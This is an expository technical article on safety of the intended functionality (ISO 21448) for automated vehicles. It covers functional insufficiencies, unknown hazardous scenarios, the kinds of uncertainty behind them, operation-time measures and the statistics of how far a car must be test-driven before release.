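# Unknown unknowns in the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), and the measures that handle them on the road

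## SOTIF and its four classes of driving scenario

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the branch of road-vehicle safety that deals with systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation they meet. It concerns functions that sense their surroundings and act on what they sense, from emergency braking to driverless taxis. The main standard is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). The standard defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or performance of a system that has no fault. The standard's glossary defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and unreasonable risk as risk that society's moral standards make unacceptable in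 the given context.

ISO 26262, an older family of standards, covers faults, which include random hardware failures and systematic errors in hardware or software. ISO calls this field functional safety.

A pedestrian detector shows the difference. Suppose a car finds people with a camera and a trained neural network. If a chip fails and the image goes dark, the detector no longer does what its makers specified, and ISO 26262 applies. Now suppose every part is sound, but the network misses a person lying on the road because its training images showed people standing and walking. Every car with the same software has the same weakness, but a workshop inspection would pass them all because no part needs repair.

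The example is realistic. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), which describes a dataset for detecting people in orchards, includes people lying down because this pose is less common in pedestrian detection and potentially safety-critical, since such a person may be unable to move to safety. The team simulated the falls with a mannequin. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared pedestrian detectors on people with different joints hidden from view. Hidden ankles, knees and hips hurt detection most, with an average disparity of 21.1 per cent for the lower body and 4.7 per cent for the head. This result concerns hidden joints, not people lying down, so it does not give a miss rate for the person on the road, but it does show that detection can depend heavily on how a body appears.

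ISO accepts that functional insufficiencies such as the blind spot could be read as systematic faults, the kind ISO 26262 addresses, but keeps them separate because they call for different measures. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and covers only departures from it, so it does not cover cases where the intended functionality is itself the problem. For example, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) could not determine how the measures in ISO 26262 would validate a safety concept in the presence of sensor noise.

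### From a triggering condition to harm

A functional insufficiency can be present in a car for years without causing hazardous behaviour. The condition in a driving scenario that makes it do so is called a triggering condition. For the detector, the obvious triggering condition is the person lying on the road. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a model of how such errors arise and spread, defines the term more broadly. When an object is missed, the triggering condition also includes whatever else contributed to the miss, such as bad weather or the object's unusual appearance. A person lying in dark clothes on wet asphalt at night may therefore be one triggering condition with several parts, none of which would have caused the detector to fail alone.

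ISO divides functional insufficiencies by their origin. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the requirements. For example, if they cover only people who stand, walk or run, a detector could meet every requirement and still miss someone in another posture. If the requirements cover people in any posture but the network cannot meet them, that is a performance insufficiency. The distinction affects the remedy, because more training does little good when nobody requires the missing ability or tests for it.

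In ISO's account, the triggering condition activates the insufficiency in one element of the system, here the detector. That element then delivers a deficient output, here a list of objects without the person. The output may contribute to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle; in this case, the car keeps its speed. This behaviour creates a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. Harm follows if the scenario also contains the conditions for it and nobody gains control in time.

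A functional insufficiency does not always lead to hazardous behaviour. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of object detection with lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), warns against judging a scenario by the detector's result alone, since tracking, sensor fusion and motion planning lie between the detector and any hazardous behaviour. If a camera misses a low obstacle but a lidar reports it and the planner brakes, the miss does no damage. ISO calls a functional insufficiency single-point if it can lead to hazardous behaviour by itself, and multiple-point if it does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements.

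The last link depends on who is driving. ISO uses a scale of driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At levels 1 and 2, the system assists while the driver watches the road, so an attentive driver may still brake for the person. At level 3, the system monitors the road and a user stands ready to take over. At level 4, the system must also handle emergencies itself, within limited conditions, and level 5 removes those limits. A level 4 system therefore cannot rely on an attentive driver to compensate for its blind spots, as a level 2 system can.

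*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that ISO defines hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency in terms of "hazardous behaviour", which neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines. Defining hazardous behaviour through those other terms would be circular. Developers can avoid this by defining it for each project. The acceptance criteria that ISO asks for may include physical parameters that mark when a behaviour counts as hazardous, such as a minimum distance to a person. The boundary between hazardous and harmless scenarios is then partly the developers' choice.

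### The four areas

ISO sorts the scenarios a system may meet into four areas, according to whether the developers know the scenario and whether it leads the system into hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) applies the scheme to scenarios within the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a driving system is designed to work. The table illustrates the four areas with invented cases for the pedestrian detector.

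| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a person walks over a crossing in daylight, and the car stops | Area 2: tests have shown that the detector misses people who crouch behind a parked car's bumper |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a person crosses in a costume that nobody thought of, and the car stops | Area 3: a person lies on the road, and nobody on the team has considered it |

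Any example of an Area 3 scenario is given in hindsight, because writing it down makes it known. The stock example comes from the standard's forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), in which a system detects a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian and then rejects the detection because the speed is implausible. *PCICF* (2025), a framework for classifying pedestrian crossings, cites the skateboarder as an unknown hazardous scenario. The scenario was unknown to the first team that met it, but a developer who has read the ISO document already knows about it. The distinction between known and unknown is therefore less simple than it looks in the table, because it depends on whose knowledge is counted.

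Whether a scenario is hazardous also depends on how the particular system handles it. The same scenario, such as a person on the road, belongs in Area 1 for a car that stops and in Area 2 or 3 for one that does not.

SOTIF work aims to move hazardous scenarios into Area 1. A scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2 when someone discovers it through analysis, simulation, test driving or an incident. The developers then assess its risk and, if necessary, change the system. For the person on the road, they might add images of people lying down to the training data, let a second sensor trigger the brakes, or bar the function from roads where the problem is serious. If the change works, the scenario moves to Area 1.

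ISO works through an example of emergency braking in an annex to the 2019 text. The system scans the road ahead with radar, and the danger is that it brakes for no reason and causes a rear-end collision. The developers find that radar echoes from manhole covers, tunnels and beverage cans may look like an obstacle. They limit how hard or how long the system may brake, and check the known cases on a test track, in simulation or in long drives. The only known case that remains is a moving beverage can, which the developers accept because they assume that a can very rarely moves in front of the car. They then use a long drive that represents the target market to gather statistical evidence about the scenarios that remain unknown.

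Even a known hazardous scenario may stay in the released product if its risk is low enough. For Area 3, the goal in the 2019 text is only to shrink the area as much as possible "with an acceptable level of effort". Developers could not verify that they had emptied it, because they cannot count the scenarios they have not thought of. At release, they must instead argue that the residual risk, the risk left after all safety measures, is acceptable. In discussing how to set that level, ISO refers to a risk management principle that starts from the premise that zero risk is impossible and weighs further reduction against the sacrifice it would take.

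A shrinking Area 3 is also a poor measure of safety by itself. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) stresses, in its summary of the 2022 standard, that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they carry. A team might find a hundred hazardous scenarios that each occur once in a billion kilometres and miss a single common one. Area 3 would then look smaller, but most of the danger would remain.

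### From the 2019 specification to the 2022 standard

ISO published the 2019 text as a publicly available specification, ISO/PAS 21448, and replaced it in June 2022 with the full standard.

| | ISO/PAS 21448:2019 | ISO 21448:2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Mainly levels 1 and 2 and emergency systems; higher levels may need additional measures | Levels 1 to 5 and emergency systems |
| Phases with measures | Design, verification, validation | Specification and design, verification and validation, operation |
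| Final clause | Clause 12, on release | Clause 13, on the operation phase |
| Term for the trigger | Triggering event | Triggering condition |
| Goal for unknown hazardous scenarios | As few as acceptable effort allows | Residual risk that meets an acceptance criterion |
| Remote operation or assistance | Absent from the scope statement | In scope where it can lead to hazards |

In 2019, the goal for Area 3 was defined partly by developers' effort. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the 2022 text requires the evaluation of unknown scenarios to show "with sufficient confidence", through statistical testing, that the residual risk meets the acceptance criteria. This requirement is stricter, because developers cannot meet it through effort alone. For level 3 and above, ISO suggests breaking a numerical risk limit for the vehicle down into verifiable performance targets for its components,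 but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticizes the standard for being vague about how to do this.

Clauses 5 to 12 of the 2022 standard cover the work from the specification, through the search for hazards and triggering conditions, to the decision on release. Clause 13 covers the time after customers have the function. According to the summary by Reichenbächer and colleagues, even successful work under the earlier clauses may need to be reviewed because a previously unidentified hazard comes to light or because traffic rules or the environment change. Before release, the manufacturer therefore has to define a process for field monitoring, which means collecting and evaluating data from vehicles in use.

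The importance of this clause is debatable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) grants that ISO acknowledges gaps in requirements and expects repeated rounds of analysis, but objects that the standard still assumes developers can write specifications complete enough to reach acceptable risk before deployment. On that reading, the manufacturer uses the operation phase to maintain a level of safety it has already reached. If the assumption is wrong, the search for unknown hazardous scenarios continues with the first vehicles on the road, where the public is exposed to them.

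ISO has since published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI elements in vehicles and concentrates on machine learning. It adds a model of how errors arise in these elements, a safety life cycle for AI systems and their datasets, and guidance on arguing that a trained component is safe enough. A clause on measures during operation also covers retraining and renewed approval. For people on the road, the work on datasets matters most, since *PCICF* notes that it addresses the diversity of size, age and pose in training and test data. The document does not prescribe detailed product requirements, because the applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast. A related specification for automated driving systems, ISO/TS 5083, followed in 2025, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving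 Vehicles* (2025) describes the phase after deployment as one of its key concerns.

ISO 21448 is being revised, but the 2022 edition remains the published standard. The revision began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. ISO's French project page for the second edition, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, lists the work at stage 20.00, which means a committee has added it to its programme. The scope statement on that page matches the 2022 edition's.

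### Terms for the time of operation

Measures that act after release, here called operation-time measures, work on two time scales. A vehicle's onboard systems have seconds or less to respond to a situation, while the manufacturer has weeks or longer to learn from what one vehicle encountered and change the rest of the fleet.

The first of the fast measures is a runtime monitor, which checks another component during operation and raises an alarm when that component should not be trusted. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) pairs a perception component with a monitor that looks for conditions in which the component's output is untrustworthy. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that monitoring relies on formal specifications of the desired behaviour, and that writing them for systems that run on learned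 representations is an open problem. For example, a rule such as "keep two metres from every pedestrian" is easy to check once the system has a list of pedestrians, but the rule doesn't help when that list is wrong.

After an alarm, the driver or the system either continues driving or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. ISO calls this response fallback. A minimal risk condition is a stable state, usually a standstill, that a vehicle enters when it cannot safely continue its trip. It reduces risk but does not eliminate it, since stopping in a motorway lane, for example, creates a new danger.

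ISO defines fallback as a response to a failure, a detected functional insufficiency or detected potentially hazardous behaviour. An undetected insufficiency therefore does not trigger fallback. A vehicle can hand over or stop when it recognises that heavy snow has taken it outside its ODD. The ODD boundary offers no such protection in the running example, because a person can lie on a dry city street in daylight while every condition of the ODD is met.

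The slow measures start from a record of what happened. Engineers examine the record, change the software or restrict where the vehicle may drive, test the result and send it to the fleet. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating how well a learned component performs in different situations, calls the corresponding aim continuous safety assurance, which keeps the safety argument valid by updating it as the system or its environment changes. The paper criticizes the fast measures for typically reporting only whether a constraint holds, without a quantified confidence in the probability of failure.

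Only the fast measures act soon enough to protect the person in the first encounter with an unknown scenario. The slow ones protect people in later encounters, provided that something in the first one prompted the vehicle or an observer to keep a record of it. The slow measures also have to continue indefinitely. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) predicts that previously unknown scenarios will keep appearing as traffic changes, with new kinds of small vehicles and new habits among the people who share the road with automated cars.

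## What makes a scenario an unknown unknown

ISO 21448 classifies scenarios as known or unknown according to what the developers know. But a scenario the developers have considered may still be new to the software they trained, and the software may handle one that none of them considered. Madala and Do (2021), in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore ask to whom a scenario is unknown. They observe that people often read ISO 21448 and UL 4600, a standard for the safety case of autonomous products, from the engineers' point of view. They add the points of view of the vehicle and its machine learning model.

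### Unknown to whom?

Madala and Do divide everything there is to know into the part that a given agent knows and the part that it does not. An agent's knowledge consists of what it grasps directly on seeing an object or event, plus whatever it infers from that. Invalid inferences count too, so "knowledge" here includes mistaken beliefs. A further distinction, whether the agent identifies the matter in front of it, produces four classes:

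- A known known lies within the agent's knowledge, and the agent identifies it, as when it recognises an object correctly.
- A known unknown lies outside the agent's knowledge, but the agent identifies the gap. An example is a runtime monitor that detects that a model is uncertain about its input.
- An unknown known lies within the agent's knowledge, but the agent fails to identify it, perhaps because of a poor analysis, an unexamined assumption or stress.
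- An unknown unknown lies outside the agent's knowledge, and the agent does not identify the gap.

Once someone exposes an unknown unknown, it usually becomes a known unknown, because people tend to learn that a problem exists before they understand it.

To show how the classes shift with the point of view, Madala and Do imagine a level 5 car with cameras and a lidar in a city full of pedestrians from many cultures. They first consider the model that detects pedestrians in the camera images. A neural network has "knowledge" only in a loose sense, which here means roughly that it gives the right answer for very similar inputs. If the model detects a pedestrian in one frame and misses the same person in the next, the second frame is an unknown known. If the training images include nobody of a certain race or in a certain type of clothing, such people are unknown unknowns for the model.

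The vehicle has other sensors and models, so one may detect what another misses. Suppose the camera model misses a pedestrian that the lidar detects, but the motion planner follows the cameras because the software gives them priority. The pedestrian is then an unknown known for the vehicle, because it had the information but did not use it. An unknown unknown would be a sudden snowfall in a region where snow is so unlikely that nobody trained the vehicle for it.

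An unknown known is something the engineers overlooked or left out. For example, they know that people of different races use the streets, but they assume that the model will detect everyone equally well and do not check. An unknown unknown is a case they have never come across, such as a pedestrian whose reflective costume leads to a collision.

The same event can therefore fall into different classes. The flickering detection is an unknown known for the model, while its cause may be an unknown unknown for the engineers until they examine the frames. Snow is an unknown unknown for the vehicle, although someone must have thought about it to leave it out.

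Because ISO classifies scenarios by what the developers have identified, Area 3 includes both the engineers' unknown knowns and their unknown unknowns, if they are hazardous. The two need different work, because a reviewer can uncover an unknown known without new test drives, for example by asking whether the team has compared detection rates across skin colours. Standard questions would not have uncovered the reflective costume, an unknown unknown, unless the reviewer had already thought of costumes.

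### New combinations and new concepts

Some scenarios are hard to foresee because they combine familiar conditions in an unusual way. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) attribute a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to a very rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

Other scenarios contain something the team had no concept of. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters. Nobody foresaw them, and many detection datasets do not contain them, so a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. The car would then predict walking pace for someone who moves about as fast as a cyclist.

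The difference matters because developers can search through combinations of features they have listed. Rueß and Burton describe a method that divides the operating context by *n* features into 2ⁿ cells and samples inputs from them. Thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion cells, too many to test one by one, but a computer can at least generate combinations and look for dangerous ones. None of those combinations will include a scooter if scooters are not on the list. Adding scooters doubles the number of cells, and each cell the team had already tested splits into one without a scooter and an untested one with a scooter.

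Estimating probabilities raises the same problem. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* proposes to define the "occurrence" of a triggering condition as the probability of encountering it during operation. Developers could try to estimate this probability for the white truck from records of trucks, skies and angles, but they would not know what to count for a condition that nobody has named. One overlooked condition can also affect more than one part of the system. In the paper's worked example, ice plates on a truck ahead expose two functional insufficiencies: the car has limited ability to observe the load, so it does not adjust its distance, and its specified evasive manoeuvre is inadequate when the load falls.

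Whether a scenario counts as known also depends on how much detail its description includes. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a description for motion planning can leave out colour and texture, while one for a camera system needs them, and that at the level of pixels the possible combinations are practically infinite. At that level, almost every frame is new. The fatal scenario was ordinary when described as "a truck crosses the road", but the visual conditions that triggered the error were unknown. A team that describes its scenarios coarsely and then counts them as known may have missed the details that matter.

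### Which uncertainty more data can reduce

Another classification is based on the cause of the ignorance. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) treat a development organisation as working from models of the world, held in engineers' heads and in documents. They distinguish three ways such a model can leave people uncertain, and explain them using a universe of two planets.

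An observer who records the planets' positions many times can build a model that gives the probability of finding a planet in a certain region. In this model, the planet's position at any particular moment is a matter of chance. This is called aleatory uncertainty, and only a different kind of model can reduce it. Newton's laws, for instance, would give the exact position from the starting conditions.

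The observer has made only a finite number of observations, so the estimated probabilities differ from the true ones. Gansch and Adee call this epistemic uncertainty, meaning that the observer is aware of lacking knowledge. Each new observation reduces this uncertainty.

Ontological uncertainty is complete ignorance of some relevant aspect of the system being modeled, and Gansch and Adee identify it with the unknown unknown. In the planet example, it arises when an unknown third planet makes the two known planets move in a way that contradicts both models. More records of the two known planets would help only if someone noticed the discrepancy and rebuilt the model with three planets.

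They apply the idea to a camera system whose developers expect only cars and pedestrians. In their example, an object on the road is a car with probability 0.6, a pedestrian with probability 0.3, and something else with probability 0.1. The system overlooks a car or a pedestrian entirely in 4.5 per cent of cases and an unknown object in 70 per cent. Unknown objects therefore make up a tenth of the objects the system encounters but about 63 per cent of those it overlooks. The numbers are invented, and those for unknown objects do not add up to 1, but the example shows how objects the developers did not expect can account for most of the misses even when they are rare.

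Further observation of cars and pedestrians would make the 4.5 per cent more precise, but not the 0.1, which represents the developers' belief that other objects exist. Gansch and Adee say that reducing this ontological uncertainty takes a more thorough analysis of the domain and an extended perception model. More images from the same streets may therefore help only if someone looks for things that do not fit the model. Annotators who label each scooter rider as a pedestrian will repeat the error however many images they have.

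Gansch and Adee conclude that observation in the field suits ontological uncertainty better than tolerance built into the vehicle, such as overlapping sensors or networks that estimate their own uncertainty, because developers can build in only what they know. That seems too sweeping for a lidar, which can detect a solid object in the lane even if developers never anticipated that kind of object. It is more convincing for software that has to choose among fixed classes. They also concede that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred, and suggest as a rule of thumb that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty concerns its correctness.

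Papers use these labels differently, so readers need to check each paper's definitions. Rueß and Burton equate "known unknown" with aleatory uncertainty and "unknown unknown" with epistemic uncertainty, while Gansch and Adee use "known unknown" for epistemic uncertainty. A claim that more data reduces unknown unknowns may therefore be true under Rueß and Burton's definitions but false under Gansch and Adee's.

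### Absent from the training data

Machine learning engineers often check instead whether the training data contain the case. This test is more convenient because a computer can compare an input with a dataset but cannot determine what the engineers knew. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), for example, illustrates the SOTIF standard's unsafe and unknown scenarios with samples from outside the training distribution.

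The test combines three questions: whether the engineers know the case, whether the training data contain it, and whether the system handles it. Madala and Do also mix these questions. They describe an unknown for a model as something it cannot detect, and an unknown unknown as something it was never trained for, but acknowledge that a model may give the right output for inputs outside its training data. The table separates the questions. Its cases are hypothetical; the flickering detection, the snow and the reflective costume come from Madala and Do, and the new stop sign comes from Abrecht and colleagues.

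| | The system handles it | The system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the case; training data contain it | An adult walks over a crossing in daylight | The detector finds a pedestrian in one frame and loses the person in the next |
| Engineers know the case; training data lack it | A person carries a surfboard, and the detector finds the person without having had such images | Snow falls where the team left it out because it is rare |
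| Engineers do not know the case; training data contain it | People in carnival costumes stand in the background of some images, with the correct label | Scooter riders appear in some images with the label "pedestrian", and the car expects walking pace |
| Engineers do not know the case; training data lack it | A new sign orders drivers to stop, and the detector takes it for another sign with the same meaning | A pedestrian in a reflective costume goes undetected |

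Area 3 corresponds to the failures in the last two rows, unless something else in the car compensates for them. Only one of these two cases is missing from the training data. The data also lack three other cases, but these fall outside Area 3 because either the engineers know about them or the system handles them.

A network can also fail on familiar inputs. Rueß and Burton note that the search methods used in training can leave it giving wrong answers even for its training inputs. Abrecht and colleagues describe detections that come and go over a short video although the scene hardly changes.

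Gaps in the training data still matter. Abrecht and colleagues accept that a network may be right about an input it has never seen, but add that errors become more likely when unseen inputs keep arriving. Absence from the training data is therefore best treated as a risk factor. A monitor for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which differ from a model's training data, can detect this risk factor, but it cannot detect whether an engineer has thought of the scenario.

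*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) refines the definition in terms of data. It counts an unseen example as a known unknown if it resembles known examples closely enough for a program to derive its label from theirs. A mirror image of a labelled pedestrian would qualify, since a mirrored person is still a person. All other unseen examples are unknown unknowns. The distinction is useful because developers can generate known unknowns automatically and add them to the training set.

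The same paper suggests that developers could argue that the remaining unknown unknowns are irrelevant because safety-relevant cases are very likely to be either known or close to known ones. Errors on all other cases would then not affect safety. That argument needs grounds for believing that strange cases are rarely dangerous. The person on the road and the scooter rider give reason to doubt this, because the horizontal body and the unexpected speed that make these cases unusual also make them dangerous.

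### A dataset in place of a specification

Developers train networks for perception largely because they cannot write down what the networks should do. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by specialists from aviation, railways and the car industry, illustrates this with the word "pedestrian". A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. If engineers write "person" instead, they have to define that word too, and the dictionary refers them to "human". Each definition depends on another word, and none describes the pixels that the camera delivers.

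People who read a requirement can fill such gaps from common sense, but a network has only its training examples. Delseny and colleagues therefore say the dataset must count as part of the specification and meet the same demands, including correctness, consistency and completeness. To be complete, the data must represent the real environment. They concede that nobody can demonstrate this for a sample if the distribution of the whole population is unknown, as it is for everything a car may meet.

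Unknown unknowns are harder to find when a set of images takes the place of a written requirement. A requirement that covers people who "stand, walk or run" is short enough for a reviewer to notice that it leaves out people lying down. To find the same gap in a million images, the reviewer would have to search for people lying down, and so would need to have thought of the case already.

The labels are only a partial remedy, because they record just the categories that someone chose beforehand. Training can also introduce behaviour that appears in no requirement, and Delseny and colleagues list identifying such behaviour as an open challenge. Abrecht and colleagues note that two networks may perform equally well by the measure used in training and still have completely different weaknesses. Good average results on the data therefore do not show which function a network has learned.

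However, a dataset can cover cases that its makers never knew about, as with the carnival costumes in the table. Images recorded in real traffic contain details that no engineer would have listed, and a network can learn from them. Abrecht and colleagues consider it an advantage that these methods need no explicit specification, and they recommend recording in varied real conditions partly to collect details that nobody specified. But without a specification, the makers have no text in which they could check whether a case is covered.

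### The open context and the contribution of AI

*On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) makes the main argument that even a more careful team with a larger dataset could not close all the remaining gaps. An open context is an operating environment that changes over time and that nobody can fully specify in advance. Poddey and colleagues argue that public roads have infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, so no description of them can be formally complete. New characteristics may also appear after release.

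The developers must therefore work with a simplified description that contains what they expect to be relevant, which depends on the system. Metal structures by the road may matter to a car with radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant until someone fits a sensor that responds to it. The system's purpose is not fully explicit either, because people can often say what a car should do in a particular situation but can't list all the situations in advance.

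Every step from the purpose to the finished software rests on assumptions of this kind, and Poddey and colleagues call the possible discrepancy at each step a deductive gap. A deductive gap in the requirements is an insufficiency of specification. Developers don't have the exact boundary between perfectly valid and invalid systems that an omniscient observer could draw, so they can't validate a system just by checking it against that boundary.

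The context is a problem mainly because nobody can establish in advance which of its details will matter for a given system, rather than because it is infinite. The colours of the houses along a street, for example, can vary endlessly without endangering anyone. By this argument, nobody can prove that a list of hazardous scenarios is complete, but the residual risk may still be low.

Developers can make the driving context less open. Rueß and Burton describe attempts to collect so many driving scenarios that the car effectively runs on a "digital rail", but object that it is unclear when a team has collected enough. Gansch and Adee put prevention first where possible, for example by restricting the operational design domain (ODD) or choosing simpler architectures. A shuttle confined to one fenced route would meet fewer surprises than a taxi in a city centre.

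If the open world causes the problem, replacing the neural networks with hand-written rules would not solve it. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) address this point in *What's Really Different with AI?*, responding to safety researcher Philip Koopman's slogan "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". The Vee, or V-model, is a development process in which engineers match each level of specification with tests. Nolte and colleagues agree that learned components strain this process, but see the uncertainty of the open context as the root cause of difficulties that affect automated driving in general.

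In a hypothetical example, a car approaches a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The car is driving too fast to stop in time because nobody specified that hidden areas may contain people. This insufficiency exists before anyone decides how to build the system, so a program of hand-written rules and a neural network would both inherit it. Once the engineers recognise the problem, they can require the car to take hidden areas into account. If they use a neural network, they can then derive a further requirement that its training data contain labelled hidden areas.

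Nolte and colleagues do assign some difficulties to AI itself. Engineers cannot follow how a large network arrives at its output, small changes to an input can change the output considerably, and arguments about class labels and dataset coverage have no counterpart in conventional software. Abrecht and colleagues similarly sort fourteen safety concerns into four categories. They consider two of these, the open-world context and the analysis and evaluation of a component, relevant to any component of an automated car, and the other two, data and the characteristics of neural networks, specific to deep learning.

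Neither paper measures how much of the risk comes from each source. The pedestrian between parked cars is a familiar danger, so the example illustrates a gap in a specification better than an unknown unknown. The distinction between the sources is still convincing, because each can cause failures without the other. Engineers who wrote every rule by hand would still not have known about scooters before they appeared, and a network could lose a pedestrian between two frames even if the engineers had a complete list of everything on the road. AI adds to the risk mainly by causing failures in scenarios that the engineers believed they had covered.

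Nolte and colleagues recommend that developers address the unknown unknowns that come from the open world by writing down their assumptions about the environment and checking them throughout the system's life. An assumption such as "everyone on the carriageway is upright" may be wrong, but once it is written down, a single field report can refute it.

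## Why testing before release cannot find every hazardous scenario

Developers cannot list the scenarios they have missed, but they can estimate the remaining risk before release by driving the car in ordinary traffic and counting how often something goes wrong. If the drive resembles later use, unknown scenarios will occur about as often as they will after release. This is difficult because the drive has to be very long.

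### How far a car must drive without a failure

Suppose serious failures occur independently of one another at a constant average rate of *r* per kilometre. The number of failures over a distance *n* then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−rn). A car whose true rate is exactly *r* can therefore get through the drive by luck with that probability. To claim with confidence *C* that the rate is below *r*, the developers must make this probability no larger than 1 − *C*:

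e^(−rn) ≤ 1 − C, and therefore n ≥ −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95 per cent confidence, the factor −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the car must drive, without a failure, about three times the average distance between failures at the rate *r*.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so *n* is 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving round the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

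This is the shortest possible test because it allows no deaths, and a good car may well fail it. By the same formula, the expected number of deaths over 275 million miles for a car twice as safe as the average is about 1.5, so the car would have only about a 22 per cent chance of completing the distance without one.

A larger figure, 6.62 billion km, is often quoted for motorway driving. It comes from *The Release of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) by Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner, who were addressing a different question. They assumed that an automated car is twice as safe as the average on German motorways, where there is about one fatal accident per 662 million km. They then calculated how far such a car must be driven for an even chance of showing that it is safer than average, with a 5 per cent risk of error. The result is about ten times the average distance between fatal accidents.

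By a rough calculation, a car no safer than average would be expected to have ten fatal accidents over 6.62 billion km, and would have about a 3 per cent chance of four or fewer. A car twice as safe would be expected to have five, and would have a 44 per cent chance of four or fewer. The result depends heavily on how safe the car is assumed to be. A car ten times as safe as average would have roughly a three in four chance of passing a test that requires about 2 billion km without a fatal accident.

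Developers can shorten the test drive by counting something more frequent than deaths. If they count crashes that occur once in a million kilometres, three million kilometres are enough. But a low crash rate supports a claim about deaths only if the usual ratio of crashes to deaths holds for the automated car. A car that rarely has minor collisions but cannot detect people lying on the road would have a different ratio. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) notes that the rarest events often matter most to the release decision, so safety remains uncertain even after millions of miles.

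What testing finds also depends on the route. According to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021), the chance of meeting unknown situations rises considerably in complex environments such as urban traffic. Kilometres driven on motorways therefore provide little evidence that a vehicle is safe on city streets.

### From an acceptance criterion to a validation target

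The SOTIF standard uses the same formula for less demanding claims. An acceptance criterion sets how much risk is tolerable, and a validation target turns that limit into a test result that developers can check. An annex to the 2019 text works through the example of an emergency braking system's false alarms, which can lead to rear-end collisions.

Developers first use crash statistics to calculate the average distance driven between rear-end collisions at each speed limit. They multiply the number of cars by the average distance each travels in a year, then divide by the yearly number of these collisions. ISO assumes that the public accepts the existing collision rate, so the braking system must not expose its users to a higher one. Because some collisions in the statistics follow justified braking, developers also apply a coefficient to avoid setting the target too low.

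Many false alarms do no harm because the driver behind has enough room or reacts quickly enough. To find the share that ends in a collision, developers simulate two cars at the same speed, drawing the gap and the rear driver's reaction time at random. The front car brakes for no reason, at up to 0.9 g, and they record whether the second car hits it. Multiplying the accepted distance between collisions by this share gives the required distance between false alarms.

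Suppose, using invented numbers, that rear-end collisions occur once in 2 million km and that one false alarm in ten causes a collision. The system may then raise at most one false alarm per 200,000 km. Another annex gives the failure-free formula derived above, which ISO takes from a 1997 paper by Bev Littlewood and David Wright on testing safety-critical software. By this formula, driving 200,000 km without a false alarm would give 63 per cent confidence that the system meets the limit. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 600,000 km, and 99 per cent about 920,000 km.

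A manufacturer can manage these distances, but largely because of the benchmark chosen. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, examine the corresponding example in the 2022 standard, which compares false alarms directly with human rear-end collisions. This comparison is strict, since not every false alarm causes a crash. But it also does not account for the rear-end collisions that emergency braking cannot prevent, so a system that just met the benchmark might cause more collisions than it prevented.

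Developers also have to repeat the derivation for each hazardous behaviour they have identified. The false-alarm drive covers unknown causes of false alarms, such as a kind of roadside metal that nobody considered. It gives no assurance about types of hazardous behaviour that the team never defined, because the team does not count them during the drive.

### Ways to shorten the drive

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches to reducing the test distance and report no overall saving. They judge that every approach has substantial shortcomings and that no alternative can fully replace test drives in real traffic. Their analysis is still useful because it shows where each approach would save distance.

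Some of the reduction in test distance comes from accepting less evidence. ISO 21448 sets no minimum confidence level, and raising the level from the example's to 99 per cent multiplies the distance by 4.6. (The paper gives the example's level as 67 per cent, but the factor fits 63 per cent, the value in the 2019 annex.) Lowering the level from 99 to 63 per cent cuts the distance by almost four fifths, but a system exactly at the limit would then pass 37 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent.

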